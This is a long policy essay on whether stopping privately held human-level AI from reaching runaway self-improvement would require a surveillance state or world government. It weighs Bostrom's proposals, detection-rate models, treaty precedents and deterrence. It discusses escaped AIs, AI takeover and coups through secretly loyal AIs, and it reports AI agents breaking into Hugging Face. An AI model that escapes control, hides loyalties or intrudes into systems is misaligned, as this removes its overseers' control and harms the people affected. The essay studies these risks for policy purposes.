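*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

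The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake.
- People have widely varying motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

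Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. Governments could not confiscate materials that are everywhere, and threats would not deter people who are willing to die. The police would have to catch people before they acted, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

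As with this bomb, a small group could get a leaked human-level AI and use it. But people might start runaway growth without wanting to destroy anything. They might be curious, hope to get rich, or believe the stronger AI would stay under control. The share of holders of a copy who would try is therefore probably much higher than one in a million, especially since people who seek an illegal copy are not a random sample of the public.

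Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### What it would take to watch everyone

Bostrom's example of intensive surveillance is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he made Orwellian on purpose. The system works in four steps:

1. Cameras and microphones in the tag continuously upload encrypted video and sound.
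2. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer reviews it.
4. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone, an inspector or the police.

People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can watch them, which include most buildings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them.

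Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year, an assumed future price. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself at that price by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

The labour this surveillance needs depends on how often the AI raises an alarm. If it flagged each person once a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the monitoring stations would need about 8 million full-time officers. Bostrom also describes a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each anonymised recording, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation. At one alarm per person per month, each citizen would have to watch an average of 1,200 recordings a year.

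Even this system might miss a seed, because a human-level AI can work for months without anyone touching a keyboard. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since the cameras would record everything people typed and read. But the cameras might record only the ten minutes in which the holder started a program and asked it to make a model more efficient, and this would look like ordinary programming. If an AI had escaped and had no human holder, there would be no tag wearer to monitor.

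According to Bostrom, whether preventive policing works depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is, and whether police can distinguish it from permitted behaviour. A seed may need a long time, which helps the police, but its work is hard to see and resembles legal research. Monitoring computers would therefore reveal more than monitoring people.

### How many attempts the police must catch

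The amount of surveillance needed can be estimated with a simple formula. Let *n* be the number of holders, *a* the chance that each one attempts to start runaway growth in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody stops it. Let *d* be the detection rate, meaning the share of attempts that the police find and stop in time. Then:

expected runaways per year = n × a × s × (1 − d)

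The table shows the detection rate a government would need to keep runaways to an average of no more than one a century, if each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year.

| Holders | Chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds | Runaways a year without policing | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
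| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the surveillance needed depends on how many copies are in circulation and how likely a small start is to succeed. A law against publishing weights that cut the number of holders from 100,000 to 1,000 would reduce the expected number of runaways as much as raising the detection rate from 90 to 99.9 per cent, and the police would not have to watch more people.

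The chance of success is unknown and harder to control. A single server might need decades or centuries to reach runaway growth, or only months if Byrnes is right that advanced AI needs very little compute. A government could not be sure which row of the table applied, so it might build a police state to prevent runaway growth that would never have happened anyway.

One runaway a century also falls short of full prevention, because it means an 18 per cent chance of at least one over twenty years and a 39 per cent chance over fifty. A cap that had to last forever would need either perfect detection or no holders.

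Measures that reduce the number of attempts help most when attempts are already rare. Halving the expected number of runaways from ten a year to five leaves the chance of at least one in a year above 99 per cent, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces that chance from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from an easy-to-use weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation.

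### How long the police have

A slow attempt gives the police many chances to find it. Suppose that every year they find 20 per cent of the attempts still running. The share they catch in time depends on how long an attempt takes:

- 32 years: 99.9 per cent;
- 16 years: 97 per cent;
- three months: 5 per cent.

The two longer times come from the earlier worked example for a holder with one server, and three months is roughly what Byrnes's view implies. To catch 99.9 per cent of the 16-year attempts, the police would have to find half of those still undetected every 19 months. For three-month attempts, it would be half every nine days. Ordinary investigation might achieve the slower rate, but the faster one would require near-constant monitoring of every suitable computer.

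The calculation is too optimistic in treating all attempts as equally easy to find. The police would catch careless holders first, and the best-hidden attempts would survive. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post also doubts that the authorities would see much, because only chip factories and the initial training of the largest models are conspicuous enough to detect. Several major advances have come from better instructions and further training, which leave much smaller traces, and a private seed would probably begin with those methods.

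### The record of enforcement

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. Only nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Secrecy was not the main reason, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans used theirs. Spies helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies.

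In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls an interview in which the weapons designer Ted Taylor said that anyone with enough plutonium could make a crude bomb with explosives and a few things from a hardware shop. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Private groups still have no bomb, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult and expensive to produce and governments control who gets them.

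Governments have been much worse at controlling things that people can copy. American agencies tried and failed to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Pirated software, malware and illegal images still circulate after decades of police work, because anyone with a copy can make more. AI chips are an intermediate case, because people cannot copy them but can smuggle them.

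| Restricted item | What another one requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Several kilograms of rare material | Nine states, no known private owner |
| H100 chips | About $30,000 and a supplier | Smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million into China |
| Strong encryption | A copy of the method | Agencies failed to suppress it |
| Meta's LLaMA weights | A download | Public link within about a week |

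A private human-level AI needs both a model file and a machine to run it on. As long as that machine has to be a server, governments can control it, though AI chips are harder to control than plutonium because they are far more common. Once the AI can run on a gaming graphics card, governments would have to suppress the file instead, and the history of encryption suggests they would fail.

No democracy has searched every home for pirated software, so the failures do not show how much a determined government could achieve. Such laws can also be useful when police miss some offenders, since taking down even half of all illegal images protects some victims. But a single missed seed could be enough for runaway growth.

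### False alarms

Because the police do not know who has a copy of the AI, they cannot just confiscate it and would have to check everyone with a suitable computer. Suppose there are 100 million such computers and 100 attempts a year to start uncontrolled self-improvement. If the monitoring system catches every attempt but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent owners, it would flag a million innocent people, or 10,000 for each real offender.

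Bostrom considers a policy of jailing people whenever unreliable evidence suggests a more than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks the public would strongly support it after losing several cities, even though it could mean jailing about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio in this example, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent owner in 10,000, although the work it was looking for would closely resemble ordinary programming.

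A high rate of false alarms would be easier to bear if the responses were milder. Bostrom suggests that the authorities could bar people under weak suspicion from buying dangerous equipment, or require only people on a list to wear tags. For AI, an alarm might lead to a request for an explanation or an inspection of the server. A million inspections a year would be a great nuisance, but not intolerable as a million arrests would be.

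Bostrom expects people to support strong preventive measures after cities have been destroyed, and says they may never accept them without such clear evidence. Runaway growth might provide no comparable warning. Governments would then have to impose surveillance on people who had never seen a disaster, and a successful policy would keep them from seeing one.

### Abuse of power

Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance could help dictators resist rebellion, leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and make everyone more cautious about what they say. He says little more about these dangers because he considers them well known and wants to offer only one consideration in favour of surveillance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that constant worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea, citing the risk of permanent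 totalitarian rule. Another writer on the forum, dsj, thinks that people worried about AI are making this risk worse, because severe controls on chips and other AI resources could help create a permanent dictatorship, particularly while many democracies are weakening.

Living in a democracy offers only partial protection. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and cites the international trade in surveillance technology as evidence that authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian states. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, describes a dispute over how much the American defence department could use Anthropic's AI to monitor people in the United States and compile information about them. Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow some uses. The company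 lost its government contract and went to court over being labelled a national security threat by the government. A government that built its own monitoring AI would not depend on an outside supplier that could refuse.

Surveillance might also increase the number of people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises some of its victims, so expanding surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and lead to demands for more surveillance. In the formula above, raising the detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of missed attempts, but the gain disappears if the new measures also double the number of people who try.

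Ćirković's main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so it shows that the effect is imaginable but not how large it is. The effect would matter less for holders who wanted money than for those who wanted revenge. Still, Tabarrok (2022) also concludes in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state might not reduce the risk of human extinction and could even increase it.

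### The enforcers' own copies

Monitoring 100 million computers would itself take 100,000 copies of a human-level AI, if each copy could watch a thousand computers. The authorities could keep these copies in a few guarded data centres, but the agencies running them would have far more chips than a private holder and would often have permission to work in secret.

Suppose there are 200 such agencies, roughly one per country. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody inside a given agency tries to start runaway growth, and that half of the attempts succeed because the agencies have so many chips. The agencies alone would then cause 0.1 runaways a year, ten times the target. Meeting the target would require catching at least 90 per cent of their attempts.

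One proposal, David Brin's "transparent society", is to let people watch the authorities as well. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it a myth in 2008. A citizen who sees an officer abusing the system cannot order the officer to stop, so the arrangement still depends on courts and elections that the government obeys.

Complete openness could make an attempt easier to start as well as easier to detect. If everybody could look inside the agencies' data centres, thieves could study how guards protected the weights. Openness about research would also give holders better methods.

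Bostrom's alternative is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. If each of three bodies had a one in ten chance of being corrupt, and their failures were independent, the chance of all three being corrupt would be one in a thousand. A ruler who could appoint the heads of all three would remove most of this protection.

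### Monitoring that reports only violations

An AI could do the monitoring and alert a human only when it found forbidden work. Officials who might gossip about people's files or use them for blackmail would then never see most of them.

*What does privacy mean now*, a blog post, argues that this would not be enough, because people react to a machine that seems conscious as if a person were present. They therefore behave in private as though they were in public, even with encryption or anonymity. The argument applies strongly to a talking assistant or a camera worn around the neck, but much less to a meter in a data centre that records how long a group of chips has been working.

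It also matters who decides what counts as a violation. A software update could turn a system for detecting unauthorised AI research into one for detecting political opposition. Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning about cameras in homes that the police could turn on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there if worse people came to power. A holder could also tamper with a monitor on their own computer, so monitoring would be most reliable in large data centres, where a private seed is least likely to be.

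Nielsen is more hopeful that people could design surveillance to protect liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet he thinks large technology companies have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. Past surveillance systems mostly served the government in power, with little outside oversight, so he expects that nobody has tried many of the obvious improvements.

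Nielsen calls his goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong safeguards, mathematically proven where possible. He has not designed such a system, and he is wary of Bostrom's version. The record of companies such as Apple gives only limited support for his hope, because they cannot imprison their customers, whereas a system for preventing runaway AI would have to be able to stop people by force.

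### Controls short of a surveillance state

Much of this argument is about extreme measures that few AI regulators propose. When Mowshowitz rejects talk of a surveillance state, he is referring only to ordinary chip controls. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* similarly defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track all AI chips so that neither could secretly break an agreement. Critics had called the plan a "global panopticon". The post repeats a story, whose source its author could not find, about a Washington insider who kept proposing ordinary regulation to people in Silicon Valley and was told each time that only a world dictatorship could enforce it.

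These replies are convincing as long as a dangerous AI needs specialised chips. Officials can use a register of chips to see who owns a server without reading anyone's messages, and a rental company can ask who its customers are without installing cameras in their homes. But the replies do not show that such controls would catch every seed. In the example with 1,000 holders, ordinary controls might be enough if they helped the police stop 90 per cent of attempts. With 100,000 holders, the same controls would allow an average of one runaway a year.

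Bostrom also supports narrower measures. He suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Barnett's advice to rent out AI chips instead of selling them to small buyers follows the same principle of placing the monitoring on a small number of suppliers, and most people would never notice it. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a while.

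Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time, because full surveillance would take years to build and might be needed within days. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. A chip register would give such a government much less power, but it would also take years to complete. Mowshowitz thinks laying the groundwork early is the way to limit dangerous AI with the least loss of freedom. If officials began the register only after human-level AI could run on consumer hardware, they would have to trace millions of gaming cards that people already owned.

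## Whether enforcement would take a world government

A national government can register chips and search buildings only on its own territory. If another country lets people run human-level AI without interference, the rest of the world must persuade or force it to stop them, or accept the risk. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, review proposals for making every AI in the world safe. They think a ban on self-improving AI would be difficult to enforce in a divided world, and that only a powerful global government could make it work.

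"World government" could mean a sovereign state with its own police everywhere, a treaty organisation that sends inspectors, a few great powers that force the rest to comply, or one AI project strong enough to stop all others.

### How much a safe haven would matter

A world government would help mainly by reaching havens, the countries that refuse to cooperate. How much this would help depends on how well police stop attempts everywhere else. In the earlier example, 1,000 holders would cause an average of ten runaways a century if nobody policed them. The table gives the average if cooperating countries stop a given share of attempts and the havens stop none.

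| Attempts stopped in cooperating countries | No havens | 5% of holders in havens | A third of holders in havens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

If the police stop 90 per cent of attempts and only a few holders are in havens, closing the havens lowers the average number of runaways per century from 1.5 to 1. If the police stop 99.9 per cent, closing the havens cuts the average to a fiftieth. A world government therefore adds little while national police still miss many holders at home.

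That changes if havens attract holders. Weights are easy to send across borders, and a holder could rent a server in a haven without leaving home. If a third of all holders are in havens, better policing elsewhere hardly helps.

### A sovereign world state

A world state would have no foreign havens to deal with, because its police could enter any building. But they would have no more power in any one place than national police have at home, and national police sometimes miss dangerous groups. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo built a plant for the nerve gas sarin on its own land in Japan. The group killed eight people with the gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. No border or foreign government stood in the way of the police, but they did not stop the group before it attacked the Tokyo underground nine months later and killed at least a dozen more. A server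 in a rented office in Texas would be as hard for a world government to find as it is for the American government.

Turchin and colleagues doubt that a world government would form peacefully under present conditions. They can imagine one forming if a single country gained an overwhelming military advantage, or if a disaster frightened most countries into handing their sovereignty to the United Nations. Their examples of such a disaster include a computer virus that crashes hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants, and a self-improving AI that fails spectacularly before it becomes too strong to stop. The United States and China responded to the much milder AI break-ins of 2026 by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

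### A treaty body with inspectors

A weaker arrangement would be a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Turchin and colleagues describe an AI agency whose members would follow safety rules and admit inspectors, and in return would learn about each other's recent results. If a country sheltered holders, the agency would report it, and other countries would have to impose sanctions or use force.

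Turchin and colleagues think an agency like the IAEA would be too slow for AI. An AI agency would need much tighter and faster controls, and the power to use force, possibly including cyber weapons or even nuclear ones. They say such an agency would in effect be a world government designed to contain AI.

Whether they are right depends on how fast a private copy can grow. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006, more than four years later. A response at that speed would be fast enough for the 16-year attempt in the earlier example, but far too slow for the three-month one. The case for giving an agency its own weapons therefore depends on an assumption about growth that nobody has been able to confirm.

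A treaty body also deals with governments, and private holders are not parties to the treaty, so the agency would have to judge whether each country's police were looking for them seriously enough. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body with about 40 members, already does something similar for money laundering without a world government. It reviews countries' laws and policing and publishes a list of those that fall short. Banks then treat business with those countries as risky, which is expensive enough that most governments adopt the rules. Nearly every country now has a law against money laundering, but catching the people who break it has been much harder. A UN study estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

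### A few great powers that compel the rest

Turchin and colleagues suggest that if the most developed countries banned dangerous self-improving systems, their laws might stand in for a global ban. Military coalitions could enforce the ban in smaller countries that refused it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise relies on a core made up of the United States and China.

Such a core would have one strong way to put pressure on a haven short of war. Because its members and their close partners make nearly all advanced chips, they could refuse to sell any to the haven, whose holders would then have to rely on old or smuggled ones. The United States already restricts chips by national law, although Turchin and colleagues say that restricting scarce inputs such as chips would require a global authority. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy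 was the H200, and they needed a licence for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American government had also just tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. Some chips get past these controls, as the smuggling cases show, but the controls cover much of the world without a global authority.

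If withholding chips failed, the core could use force. The closest precedent for a country that shelters a private group is Afghanistan. The United States attacked less than a month after 11 September 2001, and the Taliban government, which had refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, fell within about two months. The United States took almost ten years to find Osama bin Laden, who was by then living in Pakistan. Copies of an AI would be easier to move than a person, so a great power could overthrow a government that protects holders and still not get the copies.

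Turchin and colleagues' example of an enforcing coalition is the one that invaded Iraq in 2003. It was looking for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and found no active programmes. Evidence that a country was hiding a file and a few servers would be weaker still, so mistaken wars would be a serious risk. Invasion also fails against a country that can retaliate. No coalition is likely to invade nuclear-armed North Korea over some servers, and nobody could compel the United States or China if either broke its own rules.

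### One dominant AI project

The strongest form of global control would be an AI that enforces the cap on other AIs. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the 2007 paper that introduced capped intelligence, later proposed an "AI nanny" to keep the world under control while people work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Turchin and colleagues describe the nanny as somewhat more intelligent than a human, with an explicit set of goals, connections to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, and control of a huge force of robots. Goertzel's version would itself be capped, because it would resist rapid changes to its own intelligence, and it would hand over to a more capable AI within 200 years.

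An AI nanny could find a haven's servers and send robots to seize them without help from the haven's government. Turchin and colleagues also describe weaker versions. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. Another is a large international project whose AI draws on a vast store of recorded knowledge, so that it can be useful without being good at improving itself.

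Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving nearly all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. The nanny would have to understand what people want and keep the same goals for generations, and a mistake could be permanent. If developers could build such a nanny safely, they would have much less need for one.

Turchin and colleagues add that the proposal does not explain how the nanny would get its power. If a single country built it to suppress foreign AI projects, other countries could regard this as an act of war and might strike, even with nuclear weapons, before it was finished. In their view, countries building it together would probably need a united world government first, which would make the nanny a possible tool for that government rather than a substitute for it.

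A nanny would also be worth stealing. Turchin and colleagues suggest that its size would keep it from leaking onto the internet. That was a reasonable hope in 2019, but a model with 2.8 trillion weights now fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied the weights would have an AI slightly above human level, and could train it to stop resisting change.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other without a common authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the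 data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to intervene whether or not a rival can control its superintelligence, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could threaten the survival of every other state. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep this standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, let each other see into their data centres, and build them far from cities.

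Under a cap, deterrence could give great powers a reason not to build AI above human level, without a world government. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to stop private groups. They say deterrence restrains the intentions of superpowers, and they propose a separate policy of nonproliferation for terrorists and small pariah states. That policy includes tracking chips and stopping smugglers, protecting model weights from theft, and encouraging companies to detect and refuse malicious use.

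The threat of sabotage is weak against a small group because the group risks little money. Suppose every project has a 95 per cent chance of being sabotaged before it succeeds. A state that spends $50 billion would need to value success at more than $1 trillion to justify the gamble, while a holder who risks one $300,000 server would need to value it at only $6 million. A holder might also fear prison, but someone who expected to control a superintelligence, or did not care about surviving, could easily accept that risk.

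The 95 per cent figure is also far too high when applied to the holder. Saboteurs can hit a data centre with 100,000 chips because they know where it is, but they can't bomb a server they haven't found. If the server is in a shared office building, bombing it would also endanger the other tenants, which is much less of a problem at a site far from a city.

Deterrence might still reach private groups indirectly, if countries threatened to punish governments that failed to police their own territory. A government would probably close down the holders it knew about, but most governments would not know who their holders were. A government would also have to convince angry rivals that it was not behind an attack by a private AI. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar problem in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote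 that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. OpenAI needed a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, which would be a long time in a crisis between nuclear powers.

### What arms inspectors have found and missed

Governments have restrained dangerous weapons by treaty for decades without a world government. Three of these agreements show what inspectors can and cannot do.

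| Agreement | Who stayed outside | What inspectors achieved | What they missed or could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | In 1992 they found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted | Secret programmes in Iraq before 1991 and Libya before 2003, and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007 |
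| New START, on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons (2011–2026) | Every other nuclear-armed state | 328 inspections of missile, submarine and bomber bases | Warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit, and everything after inspections stopped in 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | Egypt, Israel and North Korea, out of nearly 200 states | By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes | Weapons that Syria used after it joined in 2013, and mustard gas that Islamic State used in 2015 |

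In all three cases, inspectors were good at counting what governments had declared but much worse at finding what they had hidden. Iraq was a member of the nuclear treaty and received regular inspections while it tried to enrich uranium for a bomb at other sites. Members responded in 1997 with an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each country can choose whether to accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has, partly because a demand would be an open accusation.

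New START worked because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and expensive. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year and watch it by satellite. AI data centres with 100,000 chips are also large and expensive. But such an arrangement depends heavily on politics. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

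The chemical weapons ban is the closest comparison to a cap on privately held AI, because a small group can make chemical weapons from ordinary industrial materials. Islamic State did so on territory that neither Syria nor Iraq controlled. Both countries had joined the treaty, so universal membership would not have prevented this. The treaty could fail in this case without much wider harm, since the gas killed few people compared with the group's guns and bombs, but one such failure might be enough to defeat a cap on AI.

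Nuclear weapon designs have also leaked as electronic files. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and investigators later found electronic designs for a nuclear weapon on computers in Switzerland. Nobody could rule out other copies. A buyer of the designs would still need uranium or plutonium, whereas someone with a leaked AI would need only a server to run it.

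These precedents weaken the claim that only a world government can restrain countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, since many countries also had American or Soviet protection and did not want a bomb of their own. But the agreements are little evidence that treaty inspectors could find private servers, and a world government would have to use much the same methods, even with better legal powers.

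### The danger of a single authority

Even if a world government would help, it might be worse than the risk it is meant to reduce. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in the same book as Yudkowsky's. He points out that citizens did not overthrow the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century at the height of their power. Nazi Germany lost a war, while in the Soviet Union and China, later leaders were less committed than the founders and gave up much of the system. Both outcomes are more likely when free countries exist elsewhere, because they can win wars against totalitarian countries and show the people and leaders there that life can be better. A totalitarian world government would have no outside rival, and technologies such as life extension might also keep less committed successors from taking over.

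Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. These are his guesses, and the last figure includes worlds that a totalitarian state has unified by conquest, so a voluntary federation of democracies might be safer. Even so, it would be hard to justify accepting a risk anywhere near 25 per cent to close a few havens while most undetected holders are in countries that already cooperate.

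AI would remove another safeguard. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI could do those jobs instead. They describe three dangers:

- leaders could replace their staff with AIs that are loyal to them personally;
- somebody could build secret loyalties into AIs that appear to serve the public;
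- a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computer systems.

A global agency that used 100,000 copies of a human-level AI to watch the world's computers would be exposed to all three. It would also be the only organisation allowed to run that many copies in secret. An official who controlled its AIs could try to take over every country with a single plan.

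Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers reduce these risks by training AIs to refuse to help with coups, letting outside experts check for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies. Advocates of global controls could apply the same precautions to an AI agency. They could also give it authority only over chips, deny it an army, and make its powers expire unless members renewed them. Such an agency would be far less dangerous than a world state, but weaker against a country that refused to cooperate.

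Leaving the world divided is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which wins a race to superintelligence could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable at home and impose its will abroad. Independent countries might therefore end up under one government anyway. Bostrom argues that countries need stronger global governance to solve their worst coordination problems.

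An American and Chinese core would avoid some of these problems, since each country would have reason to watch the other and neither could control the inspectors alone. It would appeal less to other countries, because the two governments might agree to keep advanced AI for themselves, and the other 190 or so countries would have little say.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no treaty limited how capable an AI could be. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell powerful models in Europe but does not limit how capable those models can be.

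The AI dialogue between the United States and China is the closest thing to the core that Scher and colleagues want. The two countries held its first session in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no limits on training, chips or models. The two governments also used different names for the subject, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

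The next session was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

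Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement would not affect private holders in any case.

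Trump has ruled out anything resembling a global authority over AI. On the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told reporters before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

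The main agreement within the United States is a voluntary White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. None of this binds companies that have not signed or people who hold an AI privately.

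The existing dialogue is very far from the joint inspections that Scher and colleagues propose, and it depends on a trade relationship that could deteriorate quickly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

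## Defending against copies that cannot be prevented

No country is close to having the controls that complete prevention would need, and some writers think prevention is the wrong goal. They expect some copies to reach private hands and want to ensure that none can outgrow the rest of the world or do irreversible harm. By the earlier formula, making each attempt a thousand times less likely to succeed prevents as many runaways as policing that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, and it doesn't require monitoring the people who hold copies.

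*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation. It recommends adaptation alongside limits on who gets AI, because those limits also block useful work and become less practical as more developers appear. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if people could reliably stop even a superintelligence from doing harm, open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival.

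### Keeping supervised AIs ahead

One defence is to have far more AI on the side of the law than any holder has. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), quote a 2015 prediction by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman that very many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He compared this to the way most people are good and together contain the rest.

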